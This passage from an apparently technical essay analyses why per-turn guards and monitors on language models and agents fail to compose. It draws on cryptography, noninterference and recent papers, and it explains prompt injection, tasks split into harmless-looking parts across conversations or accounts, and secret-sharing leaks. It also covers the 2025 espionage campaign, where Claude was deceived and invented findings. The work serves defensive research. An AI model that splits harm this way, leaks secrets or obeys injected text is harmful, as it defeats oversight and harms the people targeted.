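The assumption of separate runs also fails, because turns in a conversation share a transcript. The basic theorem requires that the internal parts of one copy of a protocol serve only that copy, which excludes joint state. Cryptographers often need joint state, such as one signing key used by many sessions, and Canetti describes two ways to handle it. The first is to show that every protocol uses the shared part as if it were many independent parts. For example, if each session signs its session number along with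 every message, a signature from one session is useless in another, so the shared key works like a separate key for each session. The second is to use a stronger definition, generalized UC, which explicitly includes the shared part and lets arbitrary outside programs use it too.

It is hard to see how the turns in a transcript could count as independent parts, since users write things like "now do the same for the second file" because they want one turn to depend on another. A system could wipe the transcript after each turn, but then it could not hold a conversation, and by premise 1 of the proposition it could not recognise the leak either. The stronger definition fits better, but it would require the model to behave correctly whatever the transcript contains, which amounts to premise 3, correctness on every history that can arise.

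Nobody has established that a model emulates R even for a single turn. The definition covers every efficient environment, whereas training and tests cover a sample of prompts, and Li and colleagues proved that the training loss alone gives no useful bound outside the sample. Developers also cannot write a program that inspects any given agent and correctly predicts whether it is safe. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) consider an agent that runs a harmless program on its input and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether such an agent is safe requires predicting whether the first program finishes, which no algorithm can do in general.

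With limits on memory, values and running time, such a predictor exists in principle. The problem is still PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, and computer scientists expect the time needed to grow exponentially with the size of the problem. These results apply to predictors that must be right about every agent. They do not rule out a proof about a single system designed to be provable. Cryptographers work this way, proving that particular systems are secure rather than trying to decide whether an arbitrary program is.

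Finally, refusal errors are larger than cryptographic ones, and large enough to measure. As in Goldreich and Oren's theorem, the bound on the error grows in proportion to the number of runs, which is not a problem if the error of a single run is negligible. In Anthropic's test of single prompts about suicide and self-harm, 0.7% of replies were not harmless. An environment that sends such prompts and recognises a harmful reply can tell the model from R with an advantage of at least 0.7%, because R never gives one. After 143 turns, the theorem's bound passes 100% and no longer guarantees anything. Cryptographers can reduce their errors by lengthening a key, but developers have no comparable way to reduce refusal errors.

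### A specification for the whole conversation

Better training would reduce the errors, but a better specification has to come first. The following definition is an original sketch. It applies to the whole conversation and uses what the user could do without the model in place of the simulator.

Let U be a strategy for a user who starts with information z, holds one conversation with the model M and pursues a harmful goal g, such as a working piece of malware. Let B be the resources open to everyone, such as a library and a search engine. The model is safe up to ε if for every U and every g on an agreed list there is a strategy S without the model such that for every z,

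Pr(U reaches g with z, B and M) ≤ Pr(S reaches g with z and B) + ε.

Strategy S may take up to an hour longer than U. This specification depends only on the outcome, so unlike R, it does not allow a harmful conversation just because its individual turns look acceptable.

The definition also extends to repeated conversations, provided that the model keeps no memory between them. Suppose a user has two in a row. Whatever the user knows after the first is a possible z for the second, so we can replace the second with an hour of extra work, and the chance of success falls by at most ε. This leaves a strategy with one conversation followed by ordinary work, so the definition applies again. Over k conversations, the model adds at most kε to the chance of success beyond what k extra hours would achieve. A user cannot get around this bound by asking for half of a harmful answer today and half tomorrow,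 because the definition already covers a user who arrives with one half.

The same feature makes the definition far too strict. Consider any useful, harmless reply that nobody could find or guess from B, such as a long program written to order, and suppose the model gives the same reply whenever someone asks. Let z be a file of malware encrypted with that reply as the key. A user can decrypt the malware with the file and the model, but not with the file alone, so the definition counts the model as unsafe. To satisfy the definition, a model could not tell anyone anything substantial that is not already in B.

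No real user has such a file, so one might restrict z to a set Z of plausible starting points. The argument for two conversations then also requires that a user who starts in Z still be in Z after talking to the model. If Z contains people with ordinary lay knowledge, a few good chemistry lessons may take someone out of it, and the guarantee no longer covers that person's next conversation. A larger Z restores the guarantee but rules out more of the model's useful replies. It is unclear whether any choice of Z avoids both problems.

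While a conversation is still open, it is a live program that can react to another running at the same time, so no string z can describe it in advance. The simulator would have to respond message by message, as in UC. Measurement is also a problem, because a trial comparing a group given the model with a group given only the library would cover only the strategies that its participants happened to try.

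For agents, this definition may base the comparison on the wrong person. The employee in the leak example could have emailed the password without the agent, so by this definition the agent adds no harm. A definition suited to that case would measure what an outsider learns and specify the baseline for comparison.

### Cryptographic definitions for agents

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that AI agents lack formal security models like those for cryptographic protocols. It calls for a language for specifying agents' behaviour, a model of the attacker's abilities, and composition theorems that build a proof about a complex system from proofs about its components. The existing theory applies when the components are protocols. *MAGIQ* (2026), for instance, uses ideal functionalities and universal composability to analyse a system for governing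 groups of agents. Such proofs work because one can specify exactly what a protocol should do. Two other works from 2026 extend cryptographic definitions to the language model itself.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system as a learning procedure, which produces a model, and an inference procedure, which turns a prompt and a context into a result. A predicate φ(prompt, context, result) is true if the result is correct, useful and harmless. The paper does not assume that anyone can compute φ. A system is p-complete if, without an attack, its results satisfy φ with probability at least p. In the security game, an adversary tries to make φ false, and a set of labels records what it may do, such as inspect the model, alter the training data or insert text into the context. The adversary's advantage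 is the amount by which it raises the failure rate above 1 − p.

Their composition theorem covers a system in which a "creative" model proposes a result and a "boring" one accepts or rejects it. If the creative part meets its own requirement φ₂ with probability p₂, and the boring part judges the other requirement φ₁ correctly with probability p₁, the combination meets both with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. Under attack, the combined failure rate is still at most the sum of the two parts' failure rates. For example, if p₁ is 0.99, p₂ is 0.98, and an attack raises each part's failure rate by at most 0.01, the combined system fails at most 3% of the time without an attack and at most 5% of the time under one.

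This theorem allows for measurable errors, which makes it more realistic for language models than a bound that requires errors to be negligible. However, when the creative part produces a useful but harmful result and the boring part correctly rejects it, the user receives an empty reply. Both parts have worked as specified, so the bound holds only if an empty reply counts as acceptable. More importantly, φ applies to one result at a time, and the theorem combines two modules within a single turn. Extending it to a trajectory would require φ to reject every action that could complete a bad prefix, given a context that contains the relevant history.

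Villa and colleagues also show that a strict cryptographic confidentiality requirement can make a classifier nearly useless. Suppose a classifier learns from n labelled pictures of cats and dogs, and nobody who inspects it can tell which of two versions of any single example it learned from with advantage greater than ε. If the labels are swapped one picture at a time, each swap can change the classifier's behaviour only slightly, but after n swaps it should call every cat a dog. Its accuracy is therefore at most 1/2 + nε, assuming it learns equally well whichever word stands for which animal. With 10,000 pictures and ε = 10⁻⁶, that is 51%. Proofs that secure protocols compose use the same method of adding up small changes.

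*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) stays closer to the comparison between a real and an ideal execution. Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads text from a stranger, such as an email, and follows instructions hidden in it. Requiring that strangers learn nothing about the user would be too strict, since a calendar assistant has to tell people when its user is free. Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that never obeys instructions in untrusted text but carries out the same plan under the same monitor, a guard that allows or denies each tool call.

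An agent leaks the difference between two sets of user secrets if the attacker can supply the same text in two runs, one with each set, and see different results. The agent is relatively secure if the reference agent can also leak every such difference, possibly in response to different text. Suppose an injected instruction makes the agent send out the user's calendar. This is consistent with relative security because the attacker could have obtained the calendar with an ordinary meeting request. The agent would not be relatively secure if the instruction also made it send a password-reset code, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

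As in UC, the order of the quantifiers matters. Suppose the attacker may guess a four-digit code and the agent replies whether the guess is right. An injection makes the agent send the code itself. For any two codes, guessing one of them would have told them apart, so the injection satisfies the basic definition, even though it reveals all four digits and an honest run reveals only whether one guess is right. In a stricter, uniform version, the text for the reference agent may depend only on the attacker's text, not on the secrets. No single guess can separate every pair of codes, so the injection fails the uniform version.

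Dongol proves a composition theorem with one condition on the agent and one on the monitor. First, the agent may depart from the reference only by making certain extra requests, and only after it has read untrusted text. Second, the monitor must silently deny all such requests from that moment on. Together these conditions imply relative security, and one proof about the monitor covers every plan. In the main application, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof assistant Isabelle checked the whole theory, about 31,600 lines, much of which Anthropic's models helped write.

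Unlike a measured refusal rate, this result holds for the worst model behaviour within its assumptions, but those assumptions are narrow. The plan must be fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted, each injection may cause only a single call, and the model may not use a secret to decide when to obey. The attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The theory does not cover harm without a leak, such as deleted files, or agents that choose every step themselves, since they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. A monitor that denies everything passes, so developers have to check separately that the agent can do its job.

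The theorem does not justify combining security verdicts about separate tools, and Dongol finds that relative security is "neither monotonic nor compositional". One of the example agents looks up an account number and then summarises an email. The agent is secure if its only tool is the inbox, because it cannot send the number out, or if its only tool fetches web pages, because it never reads the attacker's email. With both tools, it can read an instruction in the email and leak the account number by fetching a web address that contains it.

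## Harm assembled from harmless steps

A check that examined only one of the two tools in Dongol's example would find no fault. Premise 1 of the proposition excludes such partial checks because it requires access to all of the relevant history. If the premise fails, a more capable check does not help, because it still lacks the information it needs. This has a short proof that uses a standard construction from cryptography.

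### A secret in two shares

Suppose an agent knows a secret bit s, such as whether its company will accept a takeover offer (1 for yes, 0 for no). It flips a fair coin to get a random bit r, then sends an outsider r in one message and r ⊕ s in another. Cryptographers call these two bits shares of the secret. The outsider XORs them and gets r ⊕ (r ⊕ s) = s.

Neither share alone reveals anything about the secret s. The bit r is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The bit r ⊕ s equals r if s is 0 and the opposite of r if s is 1, so it is also 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever s is.

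A check that receives one message at a time cannot distinguish the leaking agent from a harmless one that sends two unrelated coin flips. If the check blocks a 0 with probability b₀ and a 1 with probability b₁, it blocks a fraction (b₀ + b₁)/2 of either agent's messages, because each message is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A check that blocks 90% of the leaking agent's messages therefore also blocks 90% of the harmless agent's. This is true regardless of the check's intelligence or computing power.

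The same method works for a whole password if r is a random string of the same length. If the password is 1011 and r is 0110, the shares are 0110 and 1101. If the password was chosen at random, even the two shares together look like two random strings to anyone who doesn't know it, so a check needs both messages and the earlier step in which the agent read the password to recognise the leak. An agent can also split a secret into ten shares, any nine of which look like independent coin flips, so a check with nine of the messages does no better than a check with one.

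A real request for part of a harmful task usually contains some sign of its purpose, unlike a coin flip, so a real check can do better than this argument implies. The check's performance approaches the limit the argument describes as the parts look more like ordinary traffic.

### Filters that judge a text by its meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, make a similar argument about filters on a model's output. A filter passes on a text if the text belongs to a set P of permitted texts, and otherwise replaces it with something else, such as a refusal. The filter is semantic if P depends on what a text means and not just on which words it contains.

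Their theorem rests on two assumptions. One is that disguising a text does not change its meaning, so a filter that must block a text must also block an encrypted version if the user can decrypt it. The other is that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user asks for. If the filter has no information about which transformations the user can reverse, it must permit every text or none. Suppose it permitted a text a and blocked a text b. Some reversible transformation turns b into a. The model may have produced a this way, and the user may be able to reverse the transformation, so the filter must also block a, which contradicts the assumption that it permitted a.

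This is a worst case. A transformation designed to turn one particular b into one particular a is useless to someone who doesn't already have b. An ordinary cipher works on any text without that knowledge, but its output usually looks scrambled, and a filter could reject scrambled text, though this would also block some legitimate uses. Glukhov and colleagues also note that their strict result does not cover filters that consider the user's input, which would contain the instructions for the disguise. As with the two shares, the impossibility result depends on the filter not seeing part of the history.

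Another argument in the same paper applies to every kind of filter. A complex text consists of simpler parts and a structure that joins them. A user who knows the structure can ask for each part in a separate conversation. If the filter checks one conversation at a time, no single conversation contains anything that would justify blocking it. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. Even a filter that allows only two different replies lets a user extract a forbidden text one bit at a time, if the model can follow the encoding and nothing blocks the instructions for it.

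How much the parts help depends on what the user already knows. Supplying the letters of the alphabet doesn't help anyone write a forbidden text, because the user must already know the text to arrange them. Working components help a great deal if the user only has to connect them. Glukhov and others later worked on a measure of how much forbidden information a set of permitted answers reveals. The 2023 paper recommends treating this as a computer security problem and controlling who can access which tools and data, rather than relying on better classifiers alone.

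### Capabilities that combine into something forbidden

The parts of a harmful task can also be abilities of different components in a system. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models this with capabilities, such as reading a file or searching for flights, and rules for combining them. A rule (S, T) provides every capability in T once the system has every capability in S. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), contains everything the system can eventually obtain from A. To compute it, one starts with A and repeatedly adds the results of every rule whose inputs are all present, until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

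Spera's central theorem states that the union of two safe sets need not be safe. The proof uses three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and the single rule ({u₁, u₂}, {f}), where f is forbidden. In the password example, u₁ could be access to the file, u₂ the ability to email outsiders, and f the password in an outsider's hands. Then:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, so an agent with only the file is safe;
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, so an agent with only email is safe;
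- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, so the two agents together are unsafe.

Two safe sets of capabilities can combine into an unsafe one only if some rule has at least two inputs. If every rule had one input, each capability reachable from the combined set would follow by a chain of rules from a single starting capability. That starting capability belongs to one of the two sets, so if the chain led to a forbidden result, that set would already have been unsafe.

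Spera concedes that the effect is "not a new mathematical observation". Logicians described the same structure in the 1970s, and security researchers have studied for decades how intruders combine small permissions into large ones. Spera's claim to novelty is applying this structure to AI agents.

The framework also points to a remedy, which is to check the combination itself. Computing a closure is fast, and removing a capability never makes a safe set unsafe. A developer can therefore describe all the dangers with a list of minimal unsafe sets, meaning unsafe sets that become safe if they lose any one member. A team of agents is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include a set on the list. The list can be extremely long, but testing whether a given set belongs on it is easy: one computes the closure of the set, then the closure of each set left after removing one member. (One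 of Spera's theorems classes this test as intractable, which appears to be a mistake.)

In this model, an agent is "unsafe" if it could produce a forbidden result, even if it never would. An agent with file access and email counts as unsafe no matter how reliably it refuses to send the password, so a company that applied the criterion strictly could not give most office agents both. The developer also needs a complete list of rules, which is hard to write for a system that can produce arbitrary text and code.

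Spera measured how often agents' work depends on several inputs at once, using 900 trajectories from two public benchmarks of tool use. In one of the paper's examples, a travel agent can work out the best price only when it has the customer's profile, the flights and the hotels. Such dependencies appeared in 383 trajectories (42.6%), including 47.4% of those from ToolBench and 36.5% of those from TaskBench. Spera used an automated rule that counted a trajectory if some step needed several earlier capabilities together. TaskBench comes with labelled dependencies to compare against. For ToolBench, two people labelled a tenth of the sample by hand and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement).

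Spera notes that the rule might still systematically overcount or undercount, and a planned replication on two more benchmarks had no results when the paper appeared. The figure covers ordinary task dependencies. It suggests that a model of agents with only single-input rules would often be wrong, but it doesn't measure how often capabilities combine into something harmful.

### Measurements of divided tasks

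*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) was an early direct measurement of harmful combinations, using models that are now long out of date. It divided the writing of deliberately insecure code between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that complies but lacks the skill. The capable model received only harmless requests, so nobody had to circumvent its safeguards. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43% of 300 cases, according to a third model that graded the code. Neither exceeded about 3% alone, even when it worked through the parts one at a time. The contrast was smaller with another weak model, Mistral 7B, which succeeded in 24% of cases alone and 50% in combination with Claude 3 Opus.

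*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) collects questions that weak models cannot answer and strong models refuse. On 50 multiple-choice questions about biology, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When a weak model divided the questions and combined GPT-5's answers to the parts, the rate rose to between 45% and 51%. Some of that increase is due to guessing, since a weak model can pick the right option by chance, while a refusal is always wrong. Dividing questions that a strong model would answer directly lowered its accuracy. Division therefore seems to help because it avoids refusals, not because the model works better in small steps.

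The parts were also hard to recognise. A common measure of a detector is its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3, a widely used guard model, had an AUC of 0.60 on single parts, close to the limit in the secret-sharing argument. Training it on examples of the same kind raised its AUC to 0.76.

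Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, found something similar for agents that use real tools. Their benchmark has 253 harmful tasks, such as data theft and financial crime. A language model split each task into parts, six on average. Three guard models, shown one part at a time, labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. Leading agents usually refused the whole tasks but refused the parts much less often.

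The benchmarks select tasks that can be divided, so these figures do not show how many harmful tasks can be. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough indication. Of 491 synthetic programming tasks that commercial models refused when asked directly, 262 (53%) could be completed through separate, permitted requests for the parts. The other tasks failed because a part or the assembled program did not work.

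### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how a group that the company attributes to the Chinese state used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps.

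The operators' software divided the campaign into technical tasks that "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". It gave the tasks to separate instances of Claude, tracked the overall state and combined the results across sessions. No instance had the broader malicious context, so premise 1 failed for each.

Besides dividing the work into steps that looked harmless, the operators deceived Claude by claiming to work for legitimate security companies and persuading it that it was taking part in defensive testing. Anthropic's account does not separate the effects of these two tactics, so it is unclear how far either would have got alone. Claude hampered the campaign by overstating and sometimes inventing findings, for example by reporting credentials that did not work.

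Anthropic eventually noticed the attack because it was sustained, then spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts as it identified them. The company could recognise the campaign because it had records from many sessions, which no single instance of Claude had.

### When one conversation contains everything

A model with the full conversation in front of it can judge the whole, so better use of context would largely solve the problem within a single conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors on transcripts of agents whose users had split a harmful task into harmless requests. A monitor that received only the agent's current message had an AUC of 0.90, and one that received everything up to that point had an AUC of 0.96.

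These monitors were worse at detecting when the harm began. Pramod and colleagues marked a window in each harmful transcript, from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until the act that completed the goal. When set to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts, the monitor with an AUC of 0.96 raised its first alarm inside the window in only 17% of harmful cases, and the best monitor did so in 50%. Most misses were early alarms, often about preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves.

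An early alarm still prevents the harm, but it can also interrupt an interaction that would have stayed harmless. One test used transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Even when told to judge the agent's actions rather than the conversation's content, most of the models tested as monitors flagged 28 to 48% of these transcripts. A single language model wrote all the transcripts, so the rates may differ for real conversations.

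Detecting harm spread across several steps also requires the earlier steps to remain available. A long task can exceed the amount of text a model can take in, and the surrounding program may then delete or summarise early steps. Brown and colleagues observed a similar problem in a 2025 study, where a monitor that kept only a user's most recent requests dropped the harmful ones once enough other requests had followed. Keeping a record of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, worked better. With this record, the AUC of the larger of two judges rose from 0.71 to 0.86, while that of the smaller one rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

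### When the parts come from different accounts

A record of each user's requests is of little use if one person has many accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that a standard monitor caught nearly all attempts at cybersecurity tasks made within a single conversation, but only about 20% when the parts were spread over separate accounts.

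Researchers built a monitor that works across accounts. It groups similar conversations from different users, adds up weak signs of misuse within each group, and has a language model examine the group when the signs accumulate. This monitor detected the divided attacks about 30% earlier than the standard monitor and added negligible delay to about 99% of requests. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

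Similarity between requests is only indirect evidence that the same person will use the answers, and Sun and colleagues prove that no analysis can make it direct evidence. Suppose three accounts request three parts of a harmful program. One person might control all three accounts and assemble the program, or three strangers might each need one part for their own work. The service receives the same requests from the same accounts in the same order either way, so any defence makes the same decisions in both cases, although only one is an attack. Summaries, classifier scores and draft answers don't help, because the service computes them from the same requests.

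The cost of acting without this information can be calculated. Suppose that for every request an attacker makes for a certain part, harmless users make c requests for the same thing, and the service cannot tell them apart. To block the attacker's request with probability p, the service must on average block cp harmless ones. Blocking any one part stops the whole task, so the service does best to choose the part with the smallest c. If it is willing to block at most B harmless requests on average, an attacker who tries once succeeds with probability at least

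1 − B/c.

For several tasks together, the bound replaces c with D, the sum of each task's smallest value of c, and applies to the task that the service protects least well. Sun and colleagues assembled 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions. D is 1,998 for these tasks, so stopping every attack means blocking 17.5% of the harmless requests.

They also tested eight practical defences, allowing each to block at most 1% of requests of this matched kind and 0.5% of other requests. The best defence within these limits still let 97.6% of attacks succeed on the first attempt. *TwinGate* (2026), a defence designed for services that cannot link requests to users, had outperformed its competitors in its developers' own tests, but in this test it blocked nothing at the setting that met both limits.

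Three idealised defences show that exact information about each request was not enough to stop every attack without blocking harmless requests. The defence also needed information about who would combine the answers. The first defence had exact information about what each request would provide and kept a single record for all accounts. It stopped every attack but blocked 22% of the matched harmless requests. The second had the same information but kept a separate record for each account. It stopped no attacks, because the attacker used a new account for each part. The third also had information about who would combine the answers, and it stopped every attack and blocked no harmless requests.

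The two studies can be reconciled because they used different harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues mixed their attacks with ordinary programming and web-browsing conversations, so parts of a cybersecurity task could stand out. Sun and colleagues deliberately included harmless users who wanted the same functions. Which study is closer to reality depends on how many such users a service has. For computer security the number is probably large, since professional testers look for the same weaknesses as intruders, which is also why the cover story in the espionage campaign was plausible. Sun and colleagues point out that no public data shows how often people combine answers from different accounts.

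Stable accounts can help if harmless users return through accounts the service recognises and attackers use new ones. Blocking the first request from each new account can then stop every attack limited to one attempt, while also blocking about 0.8% of the matched harmless requests. But in the same setting, an attacker allowed two attempts succeeds 37% of the time, and one allowed sixteen succeeds 92%.

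Sun and colleagues conclude that a service needs either evidence from outside the requests, such as verified identities or payment records, or limits on what users can do with the answers, such as restricted tools. These measures reduce privacy or exclude some legitimate users, and a provider cannot apply them to a competitor's model that supplies the missing part. A company that runs agents for its own staff is in a better position because it can record every tool call in one place and link each call to a known employee.

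## Policies that can be violated only by comparing runs

Even a complete log of an agent's tool calls in one run can't show whether the agent violated some policies. Suppose an assistant may tell a client when its user is busy but not why, and it offers the client a meeting at 11. Whether the offer reveals anything about the reason depends on what the assistant would have offered if the reason had been different, which the log doesn't show. Such a policy falls outside premise 2 of the proposition, which requires Φ to be true or false of a single run (trajectory).

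### Policies about a set of runs

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer described the classic policy of this kind, noninterference, in 1982. Some users of a computer handle secrets and others, the public users, do not. The system satisfies noninterference if deleting all the commands of the users who handle secrets would change nothing that the public users observe.

A single run cannot show whether a program leaks a secret. For example, two programs might each receive a secret bit h, where one always prints 1 and the other prints h. When h is 1, both print 1, although only the second reveals the secret. Exposing the leak requires running the second program again with h = 0 and comparing the outputs.

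*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system by the set of all runs it can produce. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in that set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, so it can also restrict how runs relate to one another. For example, requiring the mean response time to be under a second in each run is an ordinary property, but requiring this of the mean over all runs is a hyperproperty, because fast runs can offset a slow one.

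If k runs are always enough to demonstrate a violation, the hyperproperty is k-safety. For the two programs, k is 2. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a k-safety hyperproperty of one system is an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. This restores premise 2, because a bad prefix now consists of two partial runs that differ only in the secret but print different bits. A check that receives both histories can detect such a prefix. For an ordinary program, an analyst can often prove that no such pair of runs exists. Nobody has a description of a language model's behaviour that would support such a proof. *PACE* (2026), a defence for agents that use tools, uses noninterference as a standard for comparison and does not claim to guarantee it.

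Some versions of noninterference are even harder to check. Generalised noninterference covers systems that may respond in more than one way to the same input. For any two runs, it requires a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public inputs and outputs of the second. No finite collection of runs can show that a system violates this policy, because the missing run might still appear later. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) points out that nobody can monitor policies of this form in general without further knowledge of the system.

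Removing runs from a system can also break a hyperproperty, though never an ordinary property. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system may output 0, 1 or the secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a policy that the set of possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If a guard removed every run in which the output differed from the secret, the remaining runs would reveal the secret. The policy is weak even without the guard, because a system that picks among the three options with equal probability produces an output that matches the secret two times out of three.

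### Two secure systems that leak once connected

*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that connecting two secure systems can produce an insecure one. McCullough later co-wrote *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which contains a small example in which a system counts as secure if whatever a public user observes is consistent with every possible sequence of secret inputs.

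System A receives and sends secret messages. At some point it announces "stop" and then publicly reports whether the number of secret messages so far, in both directions, was odd or even. A is secure on its own because a public user who reads "even" cannot rule out any sequence of secret inputs. A may send secret messages at any time, and one more would have changed the report. System B works the same way, except that it waits to receive "stop" instead of announcing it.

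When the two systems are connected, each one's outgoing secret messages go to the other, and A's "stop" goes to B. Every message between them adds one to both counts. If they exchange three messages and nothing else happens, both report "odd". If a secret user also sends A one message from outside, A counts four and reports "even", while B still reports "odd". A public user who sees two different reports therefore knows that a secret user has sent something. Like the two shares of a secret bit, the reports reveal this only together. The traffic between the systems hides the outside input in A's report, and comparing the two reports cancels that traffic out.

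*A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) proposed a stronger requirement, restrictiveness, which still holds when systems are connected this way. Roughly, a secret input must leave a system's public state unchanged, so that the system responds to the next public input as if the secret one had not arrived. B violates this because a secret message just before "stop" changes its report. For the deterministic machines that Goguen and Meseguer studied, restrictiveness and noninterference are equivalent. The difficulty arises with systems that can respond to the same input in several ways, as language models do when they sample their replies.

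Whether a combined system is secure also depends on how its parts are connected. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, proves that generalised noninterference still holds when two systems run side by side or when one passes its output to the other, but can fail when the second also sends output back to the first. The policy requires certain runs to exist, and with feedback a run exists only if each system's outputs match the other's inputs at every moment, so a required run may become impossible. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, prove McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes without feedback, and give a method of connecting systems that preserves it with feedback.

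An agent and its tools form a feedback loop, since each call affects the result and each result affects the next call. McLean's strongest policy, separability, still holds under feedback. It requires every possible secret history to be compatible with every possible public one, so neither can influence the other. An assistant that updates a private calendar after reading a public email would violate it.

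The leak that feedback creates can be significant. In one of McLean's examples, each of two components prints a certain message half the time, whatever a secret user does. Once they are connected, both print it a quarter of the time if the secret user is idle and never if the secret user is active. This leaks about a sixth of a bit each time, and a malicious program could exploit it repeatedly.

### An assistant that may say when but not why

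*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to agents whose guards approve one tool call at a time. In its example, a scheduling assistant must find a time for a team meeting and may share when its user is free or busy. Slots 10 and 11 are both free. The assistant offers slot 10 if another slot holds an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 if that other slot holds a confidential interview. Each offer is acceptable alone, but a recipient who knows this pattern can infer from an offer of slot 11 that there is an interview.

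To state the policy, let low(t) be the task and other non-secret inputs of a run t, hi(t) the sensitive context and obs(t) what the agent discloses. The function D keeps the part of the context that the purpose permits the agent to use, here the free or busy status of each slot. The function α keeps the features of a disclosure that matter, such as the slots offered and the recipient, and ignores the wording. A set of runs satisfies the purpose condition if, for every two runs t and t′ in it,

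if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

The assistant violates the condition because the task and the free slots are the same in both runs but the offers differ.

Pandey and colleagues prove that a guard cannot detect any violation of this condition if it examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. A set that contains a single run always satisfies the condition, because a run agrees with itself. Any alarm about a single run would be false, so this guard can never raise one. The proof does not depend on how intelligent the guard is.

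This depends on a strict notion of a false alarm. An alarm about slot 11 counts as false because an assistant that always offered slot 11 would comply. A company might accept such alarms, or it might add a rule that the assistant must always offer the earliest free slot. A guard can check that rule on one run if it has the list of free slots. This is consistent with Pandey and colleagues' theorems, under which the policy reduces to single runs when the other rules leave no freedom in what the agent discloses. But the assistant then loses some useful discretion, such as the freedom to leave its user time for lunch. Information-flow labels, which mark data that came from a secret source, are less precise. To cover this condition, they must block nearly every disclosure after the agent has read the reason.

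Without such a rule, a company that wants to detect violations can tolerate false alarms, audit the agent offline with varied secrets, or compare runs while the agent is working. It can also prevent the leak by having the agent write its proposal from the free and busy times alone. This requires an extra run and keeps the agent from putting the reasons to any good use.

Most agents choose partly at random, so the condition must be that, given the task and the free slots, the probability of each offer does not depend on the reason. A safe assistant might choose between slots 10 and 11 at random, while a leaky one might choose based on the reason. Both can produce the same run offering slot 11, so a guard that receives only that run cannot classify both assistants correctly.

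Comparing two runs isn't enough either, because the coin-tossing assistant makes different offers half the time. An auditor needs many runs with each reason, and Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number gives certainty about every possible agent. If the two distributions differ by ε, the number of runs needed grows as 1/ε², as Xu (2026) shows in *The Oversight Gap*. Suppose an assistant offers slot 11 in 50% of ordinary cases and 60% of interview cases. A standard test needs nearly 400 runs with each reason to detect this difference four times out of five, with a false alarm rate of one in twenty. If the interview figure is 55%, it needs about 1,600.

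### Judges shown one run or two

Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models as judges of the scheduling assistant, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran each of ten scenarios three times, first showing the judges one action at a time. Eight judges never blocked anything in the leaking runs. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in 3 of 30 trials, but also in 1 of 30 harmless controls. All nine blocked an obvious violation, an injected instruction to forward data outside, in every trial, so general leniency doesn't explain the missed leaks. When the same models received both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17.

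This confirms that the missing information was in the second run. The study doesn't report how often the judges raise false alarms on pairs of runs that differ harmlessly, so it doesn't show how they would perform in deployment.

In Xu's experiments with older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, a monitor had to decide whether a reply to one customer contained another customer's data. When nothing in the reply revealed the leak, monitors that saw only one run were right 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. Telling them to imagine a second run, with different data for the other customer, left accuracy at 50.4%. Giving them a real second run raised it to 65.8%, and adding an explicit rule for comparing the two runs raised it to 90.0%.

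A single run can still contain evidence if leaks tend to look unusual. Xu proves that a monitor's accuracy, averaged over leaking and clean runs, is at most

1/2 + TV/2,

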